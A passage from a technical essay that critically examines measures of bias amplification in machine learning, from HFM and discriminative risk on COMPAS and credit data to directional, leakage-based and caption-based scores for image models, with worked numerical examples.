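| COMPAS reoffending, race | 70.1% | 63.0% | 0.189 | 0.360 | −0.005 | −0.015 |
| COMPAS violent reoffending, sex | 83.9% | 1.9% | 0.002 | 0.002 | −0.005 | −0.056 |
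| COMPAS violent reoffending, race | 83.9% | 1.9% | 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.001 | −0.079 |

Discriminative risk is the same for both attributes of each dataset, which suggests that the researchers altered both at once.

Bian and colleagues label these as test results, but the numbers appear to come from the training data. The five test sets for German credit contain 1,000 people in total, so the mean accuracy must be a multiple of 0.1%. The paper reports 77.875%, which is 3,115 out of 4,000, and 4,000 is the combined size of the five training sets. For Ricci, it reports 99.579% in one place, but a single error among the 118 test predictions would lower the mean to about 99.2%. Models usually fit their training data more closely than new data, so the true test scores may differ.

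For race, the prediction disparity in the table compares white people with everyone else combined. Bian, You and Sasaki warn in *Do Existing Fairness Measures Suffice?* that merging groups this way can underestimate discrimination. If a model approved 60% of white applicants, 80% of a second group and 40% of an equally large third group, the merged disparity would be zero, even though the second and third groups' approval rates differ by 40 percentage points.

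The table doesn't show whether the disparities grew or shrank, because the paper doesn't give the label disparities, but we can estimate the one for income by sex. About a quarter of the people have high incomes, and the rate for women is 0.36 times the rate for men, so the label disparity is about 0.20. The model's disparity is 0.089, so the difference between the rates fell by about 0.11. But the accuracy and F1 score imply that the model predicted high incomes for only 9% to 10% of people. Given its disparity, that is roughly 12% of men and 3% of women, a ratio a little under 0.3, compared with 0.36 in the labels.

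LightGBM reduced the bias as measured by the difference between men's and women's rates, but amplified it as measured by the ratio of women's rate to men's. The average HFM of −0.007 means that the average distance between the sexes shrank by less than 2%, which doesn't reveal either change.

### A model that predicts the same outcome for nearly everyone

By average HFM, bias fell most on violent reoffending. The scores of −0.056 for sex and −0.079 for race mean that the average distance fell by 12% and 17%. It fell because the model predicted no violent reoffending for almost everyone. About 16% of the defendants committed a violent offence, and the model correctly identified only about one in a hundred of them, so its F1 score was near 2%. Its accuracy was still 83.9% because violent reoffending was rare.

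If a model gives everyone the same prediction, the distances between predictions depend on the features alone. Adding labels or varied predictions never shortens a distance, so a constant model has the lowest HFM of any model on the same data, and its score can't be positive. How negative the score is depends only on how much the labels add to the distances. The −0.079 therefore mostly reflects the labels in this dataset rather than what LightGBM learned.

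*Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists a lower HFM as fairer. An analyst who followed this literally would always prefer a constant model, whether it released or detained every defendant. Speicher and colleagues make the same complaint about Dwork and colleagues' definition of individual fairness, since giving everyone the same outcome satisfies it regardless of what people deserve.

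Demographic parity has the same weakness. The near-constant model's prediction disparity is at most 0.002, so subtraction would also show a reduction if the labels differed between groups. The reduction is real in the sense that a model that makes almost no distinctions makes almost none by race or sex, but it comes from failing at the task. To check for this, an analyst can calculate the HFM of a constant model on the same data and see whether the trained model's HFM is close to it.

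The few distinctions this model made are more worrying than they look in the table. The F1 score fell to zero when the researchers altered the sensitive attributes, so every correct prediction of violent reoffending depended on those attributes. Discriminative risk is only 0.002 because it divides the number of changed predictions by the whole population, and the model predicted that nearly everyone would not reoffend, whether or not their attributes were altered.

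### What remains when the group gaps disappear

Bian and Luo's clearest evidence for HFM's link to individual fairness involves AdaFair. *AdaFair* (2019) modifies AdaBoost, which trains a series of simple models and gives more weight to cases that the earlier ones got wrong. AdaFair also gives more weight to the group that the combined model has so far treated worse. A later version, in *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (2022), can aim for equal approval rates, equal true positive rates or equal error rates, all of which are standards for groups.

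On both COMPAS datasets, AdaFair did well on demographic parity and equal opportunity, but HFM still indicated bias, as did generalised entropy and the Theil index. Bian and Luo conclude that AdaFair had not fully eliminated discrimination.

The two inequality indices alone can't support that conclusion, because they are positive for any model that makes errors. Closing a gap between groups can also raise them. Speicher and colleagues trained logistic regressions on COMPAS data with increasingly strict limits on the gap in false negative rates between white and other defendants. As the gap closed, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and the overall index also rose over part of the range.

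The choice of which outcome to code as positive may also have affected the indices. In the COMPAS results, an F1 score of 2% is possible only if the positive class is violent reoffending. If Bian and Luo kept that coding for generalised entropy, their formula assigned the highest benefit to defendants whom the model wrongly predicted to reoffend. For a model that predicts no violent reoffending, $E_2$ is about 0.10 with this coding and 0.05 with the opposite one.

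On the German credit dataset, the gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity were exactly zero and HFM was negative, while the gap in predictive parity and both inequality indices were above zero. Bian and Luo take this to mean that AdaFair reduced bias in learning but left some bias in the data.

A simpler explanation is that the model approved everyone. The approval rate and the true positive rate would then be 100% in each group, so both gaps would be zero and HFM could not be positive. The share of approved applicants who are good risks would equal the share of good risks in each group, so the predictive parity gap would equal the label disparity. The model would also make many false positives, because 30% of the applicants are bad risks. Generalised entropy, with the constant of 0.5 that Bian and Luo used, would be about 0.06, as would the Theil index. Two gaps of exactly zero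 across five test sets are hard to explain in any other way.

### Validation without a known level of discrimination

The ideal way to validate a measure of discrimination is to compare it with the true amount of discrimination in each model, but both HFM papers acknowledge that nobody knows this amount for these classifiers. As a substitute, Bian and colleagues measured how much accuracy and other performance scores changed when they altered the sensitive attributes. They then calculated the correlation between that change and each fairness measure.

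For a single attribute, the average HFM correlated with the change in performance nearly as strongly as discriminative risk did. For several attributes together, its correlation with changes in accuracy, F1 and specificity (the true negative rate) was about half that of discriminative risk, though it did better on recall (the true positive rate). The average HFM usually outperformed the maximum HFM. The average HFM also correlated more strongly with the change in accuracy than a worst-case version of demographic parity for several groups did, but less strongly than an averaged version did. Replacing the original features with a neural network's internal values raised the correlation.

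Using the change in accuracy as the substitute favours discriminative risk. A prediction has to change before it can switch between right and wrong, so the change in accuracy can never exceed the discriminative risk. The two are equal in the results for Ricci and violent reoffending. Bian's finding that discriminative risk correlates better with the change in accuracy than three group measures do is therefore weak evidence for discriminative risk.

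The substitute is also a poor test of added bias. In the homeowners example, changing the group attribute would affect neither the predictions nor the accuracy, although the model has more than doubled the gap. A model that faithfully copied biased labels might lose much of its accuracy when the attribute changed, even though it had added no bias. A good measure of added bias should be zero in that case, so it should not track the substitute closely.

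Bian and colleagues defend HFM with a version of this argument. They say that because HFM covers only the extra bias, a correlation half as large as that of discriminative risk suggests that HFM captures a substantial part of the total. But this reasoning would count a strong correlation in HFM's favour without counting a weak one against it. The correlations may also reflect differences between datasets more than differences between models. For LightGBM, altering the attributes changed accuracy by 52 percentage points on Ricci and by 0.2 on violent reoffending, so those two datasets could largely determine a correlation that pooled all five.

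A second test used HFM to choose between classifiers. Bian and Luo added decision trees, logistic regression, neural networks and other methods to the pool. They then picked the classifier with the lowest value on the training data of

$$0.05\times\text{error rate}+0.95\times\text{fairness measure}$$

and compared the choices on test data. Choosing by HFM gave the best test accuracy, ahead of discriminative risk and the three group measures. In a similar test with F1 in place of accuracy, HFM again did well. The classifiers it selected were relatively weak on other fairness measures, especially discriminative risk, although they did well on predictive parity. Bian and Luo attribute the weakness to HFM's focus on newly introduced bias.

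HFM's scale could explain the good accuracy. With LightGBM's scores for income by sex, the error rate contributes 0.008 to the formula and the ratio form of HFM contributes −0.007, whereas demographic parity would contribute 0.084. Accuracy therefore has much more influence on the choice when the fairness term is HFM than when it is demographic parity. The same problem affects Bian and colleagues' plots comparing trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, where smaller values count as better and HFM does best.

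A more informative test would use artificial data and models with known amounts of added bias, and check whether HFM rises as the added bias increases. The homeowners example and the swapped outcomes are both tests of this kind. HFM fails the first if added bias means a wider gap between groups, and passes the second if added bias means treating similar people differently.

### Zeros and negative values

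Some of the zeros that Bian and Luo left unexplained probably arise because one unusual person determines the maximum distance in both calculations, as in the earlier outlier example. Others can arise when everyone has a match, as in the homeowners example.

Negative values probably arise because predictions tend to vary less than labels among similar people. Two people with the same features can have different labels, because labels also reflect luck, mistakes and facts missing from the data. A model that uses only those features has to give both people the same prediction. The smaller variation brings each person closer to someone in the other group. This can happen while the gap between the groups widens.

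In another invented example, each group has ten people. Group A has nine people with a feature value of 1, seven of whom have favourable labels, and one person with a value of 0 and an unfavourable label. Group B has one person with a value of 0.9 and a favourable label, and nine people with a value of 0.1, two of whom have favourable labels. The model gives a favourable prediction to everyone at 0.9 or above and to nobody else.

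| | With labels | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable outcomes in A | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Favourable outcomes in B | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Disparity | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Largest distance | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Mean distance | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The disparity doubles, but the maximum HFM is −2.20 and the average HFM is −0.96. When the distances are computed with the labels, four people have outcomes that don't fit their features, and each is 0.9 away from the nearest member of the other group. The model's predictions remove these exceptions, so everyone is 0.1 away from someone in the other group. Under Bian and Luo's interpretation, the negative values mean that the classifier has reduced the bias in the data, even though group B has lost two of its three favourable outcomes.

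Bian and Luo suggest generalised entropy, the Theil index and discriminative risk as companion measures. These would not be enough for this model. Discriminative risk is zero because the model uses only the feature, and the two inequality indices would have the same values if the errors had favoured group B. The label and prediction disparities show the problem directly, and calculating them requires only information that an analyst already needs for HFM.

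## Amplified correlations between group and task

Researchers who study image models usually measure added bias by counting how often a group appears together with an object or activity, which they call the task. A picture has no ready-made list of features for calculating distances between people, but it may have many labels, such as "woman", "oven" and "cooking". Researchers check whether the correlation between group and task is stronger in the model's predictions than in the labels.

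### Shares of men and women

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the first of these measures. Let $c(t,g)$ be the number of pictures that show task $t$ with a person from group $g$. The bias score is that group's share of the task's pictures:

$$b(t,g)=\frac{c(t,g)}{\sum_{g'}c(t,g')}$$

With two groups, a share above one half counts as a bias towards the group. With $N_G$ groups, the cut-off is $1/N_G$. The measure takes every pair above the cut-off in the training labels, subtracts the training share from the share in the model's predictions, $\hat b(t,g)$, and divides the total by the number of tasks, $N_T$:

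$$\text{amplification}=\frac{1}{N_T}\sum_g\ \sum_{t:\,b(t,g)>1/N_G}\left[\hat b(t,g)-b(t,g)\right]$$

In the loan example, group A has 60% of the favourable labels and 70% of the favourable predictions, so the score is 0.10. The formula doesn't need labels for the test pictures, as long as those pictures resemble the training pictures.

Zhao and colleagues tested two datasets. In imSitu, each picture has a verb for the activity and a noun for the person doing it, and they kept 212 verbs for activities that people commonly perform. For COCO, which contains everyday scenes with labelled objects, they kept 66 types of object and took each person's gender from the captions. On both datasets, they trained a model that predicts gender and task jointly, so it can use one as evidence for the other.

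Women were 67% of the people cooking in the imSitu training data and 84% in the predictions, so the gap between women and men doubled from 34 to 68 percentage points. Men's share of the people serving fell from 40% to 12%. The mean amplification was 0.050 on imSitu and 0.036 on COCO. For tasks in which one gender already had more than 70% of the pictures, it rose to 0.072 on imSitu and 0.081 on COCO. But only 46% of the imSitu verbs showed any amplification, compared with 66% of the COCO objects, so the positive average for imSitu came from large increases in a minority of verbs.

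Zhao and colleagues also adjusted the predictions for the whole test set to keep each task's gender shares within 0.05 of the training shares. This reduced amplification by 40.5% on imSitu and 47.5% on COCO, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Where the shares mislead

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that the measure can miss amplification or give it the wrong sign. The paper's first counterexample has three groups, one task, and a model that always predicts the group correctly.

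| | People | Labelled with the task | Predicted to have the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Group 2 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

The model predicts that everybody in group 3 has the task and that nobody in group 2 does, though group 2 already had the lowest rate. But the score includes only groups whose share of the task exceeds one third. Group 1 is the only such group, and its share is 40 out of 70 in both columns, so the score is zero.

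Even with two groups, errors that seem equally serious can get very different scores. Without group 3, predicting that nobody in group 2 has the task raises group 1's share from 40/50 to 40/40, a score of 0.2. If the model instead gets group 2 right but predicts the task for everyone in group 1, the share rises only to 50/60, a score of 0.033. Each model makes ten errors and widens the gap between the groups' rates by 20 percentage points.

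A large group can also account for most of a task's pictures even if the task is less common in that group. Suppose the task appears in 30 of 90 pictures of one group and 20 of 30 pictures of the other. The larger group has 60% of the task's pictures, so the formula treats the task as biased towards that group, although its rate is half the other's. A model that predicts the task for every picture of the smaller group and no picture of the larger one makes the real correlation as strong as possible, but the formula gives it a score of −0.6.

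This happened with ovens in COCO. Men appear in 56% of the oven pictures, so the measure counts ovens as a male object, even though men are about 71% of the people in the dataset. The model reduced men's share of the predicted ovens by 0.10. The measure recorded this as a reduction in bias, but the model had strengthened the link between women and ovens.

The remaining objection is that a joint change in predicted group and predicted task could come from errors in either prediction. Men were 70% of the people pictured with keyboards in the data and 83% in the predictions. The model might predict keyboards too often in pictures of men, or men too often in pictures with keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky used the true labels to distinguish the two. Among pictures of men, the model predicted keyboards at a rate of 0.0020, below the true rate of 0.0032. Among pictures with keyboards, it predicted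 men at a rate of 0.78, above the true rate of 0.70. They concluded that the gender prediction was mainly at fault. Recalibrating the threshold for predicting gender also removes much of the overall amplification on COCO.

### Directional bias amplification

Their replacement gives one score for the group's influence on the predicted task and another for the task's influence on the predicted group. Let $G_g=1$ if a picture shows someone from group $g$ and $T_t=1$ if it shows task $t$, with hats for predictions. The change for each pair is

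$$\Delta_{gt}=\begin{cases}\Pr(\hat T_t=1\mid G_g=1)-\Pr(T_t=1\mid G_g=1) & \text{(group to task)}\\[4pt] \Pr(\hat G_g=1\mid T_t=1)-\Pr(G_g=1\mid T_t=1) & \text{(task to group)}\end{cases}$$

The score is the average change after each one receives a sign:

$$\text{directional score}=\frac{1}{N_GN_T}\sum_{g,t}s_{gt}\,\Delta_{gt}$$

The sign $s_{gt}$ is +1 if group and task occur together in the training data more often than they would by chance ($\Pr(G_g=1,T_t=1)>\Pr(G_g=1)\Pr(T_t=1)$), and −1 otherwise. So if a group already had the task less often than chance would predict, a further fall in its rate counts as amplification. Comparing the joint probability with chance also corrects for group size.

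For the loan model, take the favourable outcome as the only task. Group A's rate rises from 0.60 to 0.70 and has a positive sign. Group B's rate falls from 0.40 to 0.30 and has a negative sign. The group-to-task score is

$$\frac{(+1)(0.10)+(-1)(-0.10)}{2}=0.10$$

With two groups and one task, this is always half the added bias found by subtracting disparities, as long as the labels show some disparity. The study of English learners by Wang and colleagues took its subtraction formula from the group-to-task direction. There is no task-to-group score for the lender, who already knows each applicant's group. (Wang and Russakovsky consider their measure less appropriate for allocating resources, such as loans, than for recognising objects.)

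The group-to-task score is 0.178 for the counterexample with three groups and 0.333 for the one with unequal groups. The older measure gave 0 and −0.6, respectively. The task-to-group score is zero in both cases because the models predict every group correctly.

Another of Wang and Russakovsky's examples shows what the sign adds to ordinary fairness measures. In a dataset, 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men are painting. A classifier is always right about the men but varies in how many women it classifies as painting. The gap in accuracy between men and women is the same whether it classifies a few too many women as painting or a few too few, but only classifying too many strengthens the correlation in the data.

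In practice, the two directional scores are on different scales. Keyboards are so rare that the fall from 0.0032 to 0.0020, a drop of more than a third, changes the pair's group-to-task value by only 0.0012. Task-to-group values are shares among pictures that contain the object, so they can change by several tenths. A larger task-to-group score therefore doesn't by itself show that the task influences the gender prediction more than gender influences the task prediction.

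### Masking people in the pictures

To test whether the scores separate the two influences, Wang and Russakovsky trained a neural network on COCO to predict gender and the 66 objects. They trained it on the original pictures, on pictures with a noisy mask over each person, and on pictures with each person fully masked. Masking removes most of the visual evidence of gender, so gender should affect the object predictions less. But the network must still predict gender, so it has to rely more on the surrounding objects. The table gives means and 95% confidence intervals over five runs.

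| | Original | Noisy mask | Full mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure from 2017 | 0.0101 ± 0.0040 | 0.0141 ± 0.0080 | 0.0193 ± 0.0055 |
| Group to task | 0.0009 ± 0.0017 | −0.0042 ± 0.0014 | −0.0051 ± 0.0019 |
| Task to group | 0.0267 ± 0.0127 | 0.0425 ± 0.0089 | 0.0491 ± 0.0092 |

Both directional scores moved as expected, but the older measure increased, so anyone using it alone might conclude that hiding people's gender makes object recognition more biased. The intervals for the two kinds of mask overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that full masking has a greater effect than noisy masking. Scores for other models also varied noticeably between random seeds.

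The simplest way to eliminate task-to-group amplification is not to predict gender at all. Wang and Russakovsky argue that few applications have a good reason to predict it. A caption, for example, can say "person". Measuring group-to-task amplification still requires information about people's groups, which Wang and Russakovsky think should ideally come from the people themselves.

### Combinations of objects

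A model can also learn correlations that appear only when several labels occur together. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2023) gives an example from imSitu. Pictures of unloading and pictures taken indoors each show more men than women, but pictures of unloading indoors show more women. The men are typically unloading packages outdoors, while the women are unloading laundry or dishes indoors.

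Their multi-attribute measures treat every combination of labels found in both the training and test sets as a task. The measures come in an undirected version, based on the 2017 formula, and a version for each direction. They average the absolute values of the changes instead of adding up signed changes, and also report the variance to show whether the changes are concentrated in a few combinations.

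One experiment used images of handwritten digits, divided into two groups, with white pixels in up to three corners. Each corner pixel was white equally often in both groups, but some combinations were much more common in one. Among images with white top-left and bottom-left pixels, that group's share was 0.80 in the training data and 0.92 in the predictions. Among images with all three pixels white, its share rose from 0.94 to 1.00. The single-label measures were all zero, while the undirected multi-attribute score was 0.092.

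Absolute values prevent opposite changes from cancelling. In another test with the digits, one pixel's bias score rose by 0.61 and another's fell by 0.60, so the 2017 measure gave a total of about zero. On a version of imSitu in which individual labels were balanced by gender, the task-to-group score was 0.007 with signed changes but 0.119 with absolute ones.

The disadvantage is that a weakened correlation increases the score as much as a strengthened one. On balanced COCO, the undirected multi-attribute score was 0.219 with absolute changes and −0.163 with signed changes. Stronger correlations therefore contributed only (0.219 − 0.163)/2 = 0.028 and weaker ones 0.191, so about 87% of the reported amplification was a reduction. Some of this reduction may be due to chance, because many combinations are rare and the measure selects pairs in which the group's share was high in the training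 data. A second sample would tend to give lower shares for those pairs even without a model.

Zhao, Andrews and Xiang defend absolute values because reductions can be harmful too. A model that rarely recognises when women are typing may reinforce a stereotype, even if typing is slightly more common among women in the data. This is a good reason to monitor reductions, but not to call them amplification. Reporting both signed and absolute scores, as they suggest, solves most of the problem.

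### Why balanced data give a score of zero

Balancing the labels, a common way to prevent bias, doesn't remove correlations with unlabelled features. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, imagine a dataset in which half the cooking pictures show women, but the women usually wear hairnets and the men don't. If hairnets aren't labelled, the data look balanced, yet a model could learn to associate hairnets, women and cooking.

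Their experiment with COMPAS records shows how the directional score behaves in such cases. They selected 874 people for each combination of race (white or Black) and outcome (reoffended or not), so half of each racial group had reoffended. They then used age and criminal history to train a decision tree, a model that applies a series of yes-or-no questions.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
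|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,748 | 1,748 |
| Labelled as not reoffending | 874 (50.0%) | 874 (50.0%) |
| Predicted not to reoffend | 1,145 (65.5%) | 948 (54.2%) |

Subtraction gives an added bias of 11.3 percentage points in favour of white defendants, but the directional score is exactly zero. No combination of group and task occurs more often than chance in these data, so every sign in the formula is −1. The two outcomes count as separate tasks, and their rates add up to 1 within each group. If the rate of predicted non-reoffending among white defendants rises by 0.155, the rate of predicted reoffending falls by 0.155. The formula multiplies both changes by −1, so they cancel, and the same happens for Black defendants.

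Counting only one outcome as a task wouldn't help, because the score would then be minus the average change in the two groups' rates. That average depends on how many favourable predictions the model makes rather than who gets them. The 2017 measure is also zero for balanced data because no group's share exceeds one half. For a single labelled outcome, subtracting the disparities is enough to avoid the problem.

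### Leakage

A different approach is to test how well one variable predicts another. Tokas and colleagues attribute the first such measure, leakage, to a 2019 paper by Tianlu Wang and others. An analyst trains one predictor, called an attacker, to guess a person's group from the task labels, and another to guess it from the model's task predictions. Leakage amplification is the second attacker's success minus the first's. An attacker can use many labels at once, including combinations of them, and the analyst doesn't need to list which correlations to check.

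Before making the comparison, the analyst usually adds random errors to the labels until they are as inaccurate as the predictions. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026), for example, randomly perturbs the labels until they match the model's F1 score and averages five runs. The baseline then performs as well as the model, but its errors are random.

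In the loan example, someone who guesses "group A" for each favourable label and "group B" for each unfavourable one is correct for 60% of applicants. Applying the same rule to the predictions gives the correct group for 70%. The model is 80% accurate, so the analyst flips 20% of the labels at random. This lowers the favourable rate in A to 0.56 on average and raises it in B to 0.44, so guessing from the labels is correct for only 56% of applicants. Leakage amplification is 0.70 − 0.56 = 0.14, compared with 0.10 before the adjustment.

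The adjustment raises the standard a model must meet. Random errors in 20% of the labels shrink the gap between the groups from 0.20 to 0.12. A model with 80% accuracy that left the gap at 0.20 would have zero added bias by subtraction, but a leakage amplification of 0.60 − 0.56 = 0.04. That 0.04 counts as added bias if the model is compared with one that makes the same number of errors at random, but not if it is compared with the records as they are.

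Leakage doesn't separate the two directions. It also depends on the attacker, because a weak one may miss a pattern that a stronger one would find.

### Predictability in each direction

Tokas and colleagues combine the two ideas in directional predictability amplification (DPA). For the group-to-task direction, one attacker guesses the true task from the true group and another guesses the model's predicted task from the true group. For the task-to-group direction, the attackers guess the true and predicted group from the true task. Let $\Psi^D$ be the success of the attacker on the data and $\Psi^M$ its success on the model's predictions. Then

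$$\text{DPA}=\frac{\Psi^M-\Psi^D}{\Psi^M+\Psi^D}$$

They flip labels at random to match the model's accuracy, as with leakage. If accuracy is the measure of success, the loan model's group-to-task score is (0.70 − 0.56)/(0.70 + 0.56) = 0.11.

Dividing by the sum keeps DPA between −1 and 1 and gives more weight to increases from a low starting point. A rise from 0 to 0.05 scores 1, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 scores 0.03. But success is rarely zero in practice, since an attacker that guesses at random between two equally common outcomes is right half the time. If success means accuracy, the highest possible score for balanced data is therefore (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.33.

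DPA can detect changes in balanced data because it doesn't classify pairs as more or less common than chance. On the balanced COMPAS records its group-to-task score was 0.100. The table of predictions shows that only part of this score is due to race. The decision tree predicted no reoffending for 59.9% of people overall, so an attacker predicting the tree's output does best by guessing "won't reoffend" for everyone, whatever their race, and is right 59.9% of the time instead of 50%. Tokas and colleagues measured success by the inverse of cross-entropy, an error measure based on probabilities. This measure does respond to the difference between the groups, but about three-quarters of the fall in cross-entropy comes from the overall imbalance in the predictions.

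The imbalance can even reverse the sign. The unbalanced COMPAS data include 5,278 people, and the tree also predicted their race.

| | Did not reoffend | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as white | 46.7% | 33.0% |
| Predicted to be white | 40.1% | 42.1% |
| Expected after random flips | 48.7% | 43.6% |

In the predictions, the link between outcome and race was close to zero and slightly reversed, so the directional task-to-group score was −0.078, but DPA was +0.063. Tokas and colleagues explain that they had flipped 31% of the race labels because the tree was only about 69% accurate on race, and that this made race harder to predict. But even after the flips, the expected gap between the two columns is 5 percentage points, larger than the model's and in the opposite direction. The overall share of people predicted to be Black did increase, to 59% from an expected 54% after the flips,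 and an attacker can exploit that increase without knowing who reoffended.

Tokas and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. Suppose an employer hires 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women. The hiring rates are equal, so the directional measure treats the data as unbiased, but DPA treats them as biased because the four combinations of gender and outcome have unequal counts. Tokas and colleagues recommend the directional measure for such data and DPA where equal counts are the natural standard, such as for pictures of men and women indoors and outdoors. One could also subtract the success of an attacker that doesn't know the group (or, in the other direction, the task), leaving only what that information contributes. Leakage amplification largely avoids the problem because both of its attackers guess the same people's true groups.

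### Tests of DPA

Tokas and colleagues repeated the masking experiment on 6,156 COCO pictures with 12 objects, each equally common among men and women. As they masked more of each person, an image-recognition model relied more on the rest of the picture to predict gender, according to a method that estimates each pixel's contribution. The task-to-group DPA rose from 0.023 to 0.104, while the directional score stayed at zero and leakage amplification stayed at 0.003 or below. On an unbalanced set of pictures, both DPA and the directional score rose with masking.

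A more controlled test used pictures of men and women with and without sinks, with 288 pictures for each combination. The researchers altered one pixel in some of the pictures, and the share altered was 5 to 20 percentage points higher for men with sinks and women without them than for the other two groups. This hidden cue stands in for the hairnets.

| Difference in altered pictures | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | 20 points |
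|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-to-task DPA | 0.083 | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Directional score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leakage amplification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Networks trained on the altered pictures were 71% to 75% accurate on test pictures with the cue and about 55% accurate on those without it, so they had learned to use the cue. Because the researchers controlled the hidden bias, this experiment is better evidence for DPA than a comparison with another score whose accuracy is unknown.

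They also compared nine models trained on imSitu. For balanced data, DPA ranked the models in the same order as a separate estimate of how strongly gender influenced each model's task predictions. For unbalanced data, two neighbouring models swapped places. But all nine models had the same training labels, and the separate estimate had no baseline. A measure of the model's bias alone might have matched that estimate equally well, so the comparison is little evidence that DPA isolates what training added.

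DPA still depends on an attacker, though it may be less sensitive to which one is used. In tests with attacker networks of different sizes, scores based on a relative change varied less than scores based on an absolute change. Dividing by the sum compresses large values, which could explain some of that stability.

### Captions

Counting objects misses much of the meaning of a sentence. "He has a ball" and "He does not have a ball" contain the same gender and the same object. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (2022), by Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, adapts leakage to whole captions. Its measure, leakage for image captioning (LIC), first masks words that reveal the group, such as "woman" or "he". *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) explains that a set of captions is then considered biased if a classifier can predict the group "without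 being explicitly mentioned".

LIC trains one classifier on masked captions written by people and another on masked captions generated by the model. It uses each classifier's confidence as well as its accuracy, so a correct guess made with 90% confidence counts more than one made with 60%. The final score is the result for the model's captions minus the result for the human captions, and a positive score indicates amplification.

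People use more varied words than captioning models do, which would distort a comparison of their captions, so LIC replaces any word the model never uses with an unknown-word marker. This can erase relevant differences. If a model never writes "tire" or "diaper", captions about changing either one become identical. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, instead replace each missing word with the closest one the model does use, such as "wheel" for "tire". Across 13 captioning models, this raised the average LIC value for human captions from 0.669 to between 0.697 and 0.711, depending on how they measured closeness. That value is the baseline for the amplification score, and a higher baseline lowers the score, so the choice of substitute words alone could reduce LIC by about 0.03 to 0.04.

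Nair and colleagues also propose a directional measure, directional bias amplification in captioning (DBAC). To measure the group-to-task direction, they mask the gender words and train an attacker to guess the gender. They then multiply its accuracy $Q$ by the probability of the object word, $P(t)$, divided by that of the group, $P(a)$:

$$\omega=Q\cdot\frac{P(t)}{P(a)}$$

By Bayes' theorem, this approximates the probability of the object given the group, provided that the object is the only informative word in the caption. With $\omega_M$ for the model's captions and $\omega_H$ for the human ones,

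$$\text{DBAC}=\frac{\omega_M-\omega_H}{\omega_M+\omega_H}$$

For the task-to-group direction, they mask the object words instead.

One test used human captions in which men and women appeared equally often with each object but with different verbs. For example, men might more often be lying on a bed and women sitting on one. The balance of verbs ranged from 30:20 to 45:5, so an attacker using only the verb would guess the gender correctly 60% to 90% of the time. As the imbalance grew, DBAC's value for the human captions rose from 0.64 to 0.89. LIC's values were less consistent, at 0.65, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.72. Measures that use only gender and object labels stayed at 0.50, the value for no bias.

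Both caption measures depend on the sentence encoder, the part of the attacker that turns words into numbers. Nair and colleagues tried ten encoders, six trained from scratch and four pre-trained, and calculated each measure's coefficient of variation across them (the standard deviation divided by the mean). On average, DBAC's was 60% to 85% lower than LIC's. But this ratio can become very large when the mean is close to zero, which is common for a score based on subtraction. For one model, it was 32.5 for LIC and 0.2 for DBAC, so the percentages probably exaggerate the difference.

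Every group-to-task DBAC score for the 13 models was negative, from −0.09 to −0.76. Nair and colleagues interpret this as fairer predictions of objects given gender, but $\omega$ also falls if a model mentions objects less often than people do. If the attacker was equally accurate but the object appeared half as often in the model's captions, DBAC would be (0.5 − 1)/(0.5 + 1) = −0.33. An analyst would need to compare how often each object appears in the human and model captions before attributing a negative score to fairness.

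The task-to-group score was positive for eight of the ten models trained on COCO captions. (Three other models were trained on different data, so their scores don't measure amplification.) One of the ten was a captioning model with Equalizer, a method intended to reduce errors in gendered words. Its task-to-group score was slightly lower than without Equalizer (0.26 versus 0.27), but its group-to-task score was higher (−0.09 versus −0.44). Wang and Russakovsky had noticed something similar in individual captions, where the model with Equalizer correctly described people as women but added incorrect details such as a red dress or a glass of wine.

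### Using only the test set

When an analyst compares test predictions with training labels, even a perfect model may seem to add bias, as explained earlier. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, avoid this with scaled bias amplification (SBA), which compares predictions with the labels of the same test pictures. For each group and attribute, it takes the absolute difference between the group's predicted share and its actual share, and multiplies it by a weight. If $n_m$ is the number of test pictures with attribute $m$, the score is approximately

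$$\text{SBA}=\frac{1}{N_GN_M}\sum_{g,m}\frac{\left|\hat b(m,g)-b(m,g)\right|}{\sqrt{n_m}}$$

where $N_M$ is the number of attributes. A small constant in the weight prevents division by zero.

The experiment used handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds and strokes. In the training data, the colours matched the digit 90%, 95% or 99% of the time, and the more often they matched, the more a model could rely on colour instead of shape. The table compares an ordinary model with one trained using the paper's method for reducing bias. Accuracy is measured on test pictures without the training correlation between colour and digit.

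| Training skew | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model: accuracy | 82.5% | 57.9% | 25.5% |
| Ordinary model: SBA | 0.26 | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| Ordinary model: multi-attribute score | 14.3 | 14.4 | 14.5 |
| Bias-reducing method: accuracy | 96.1% | 91.5% | 74.6% |
| Bias-reducing method: SBA | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Bias-reducing method: multi-attribute score | 16.7 | 12.4 | 26.7 |

SBA rose as the ordinary model became more dependent on colour, while the multi-attribute score hardly changed. At a skew of 0.99, the multi-attribute score was worse for the model that was nearly three times as accurate, because correct predictions on the test pictures differ greatly from the correlations in the training data. (The SBA values must include a scaling factor, probably 100, since the formula can't give more than about 0.2 with ten digits.)

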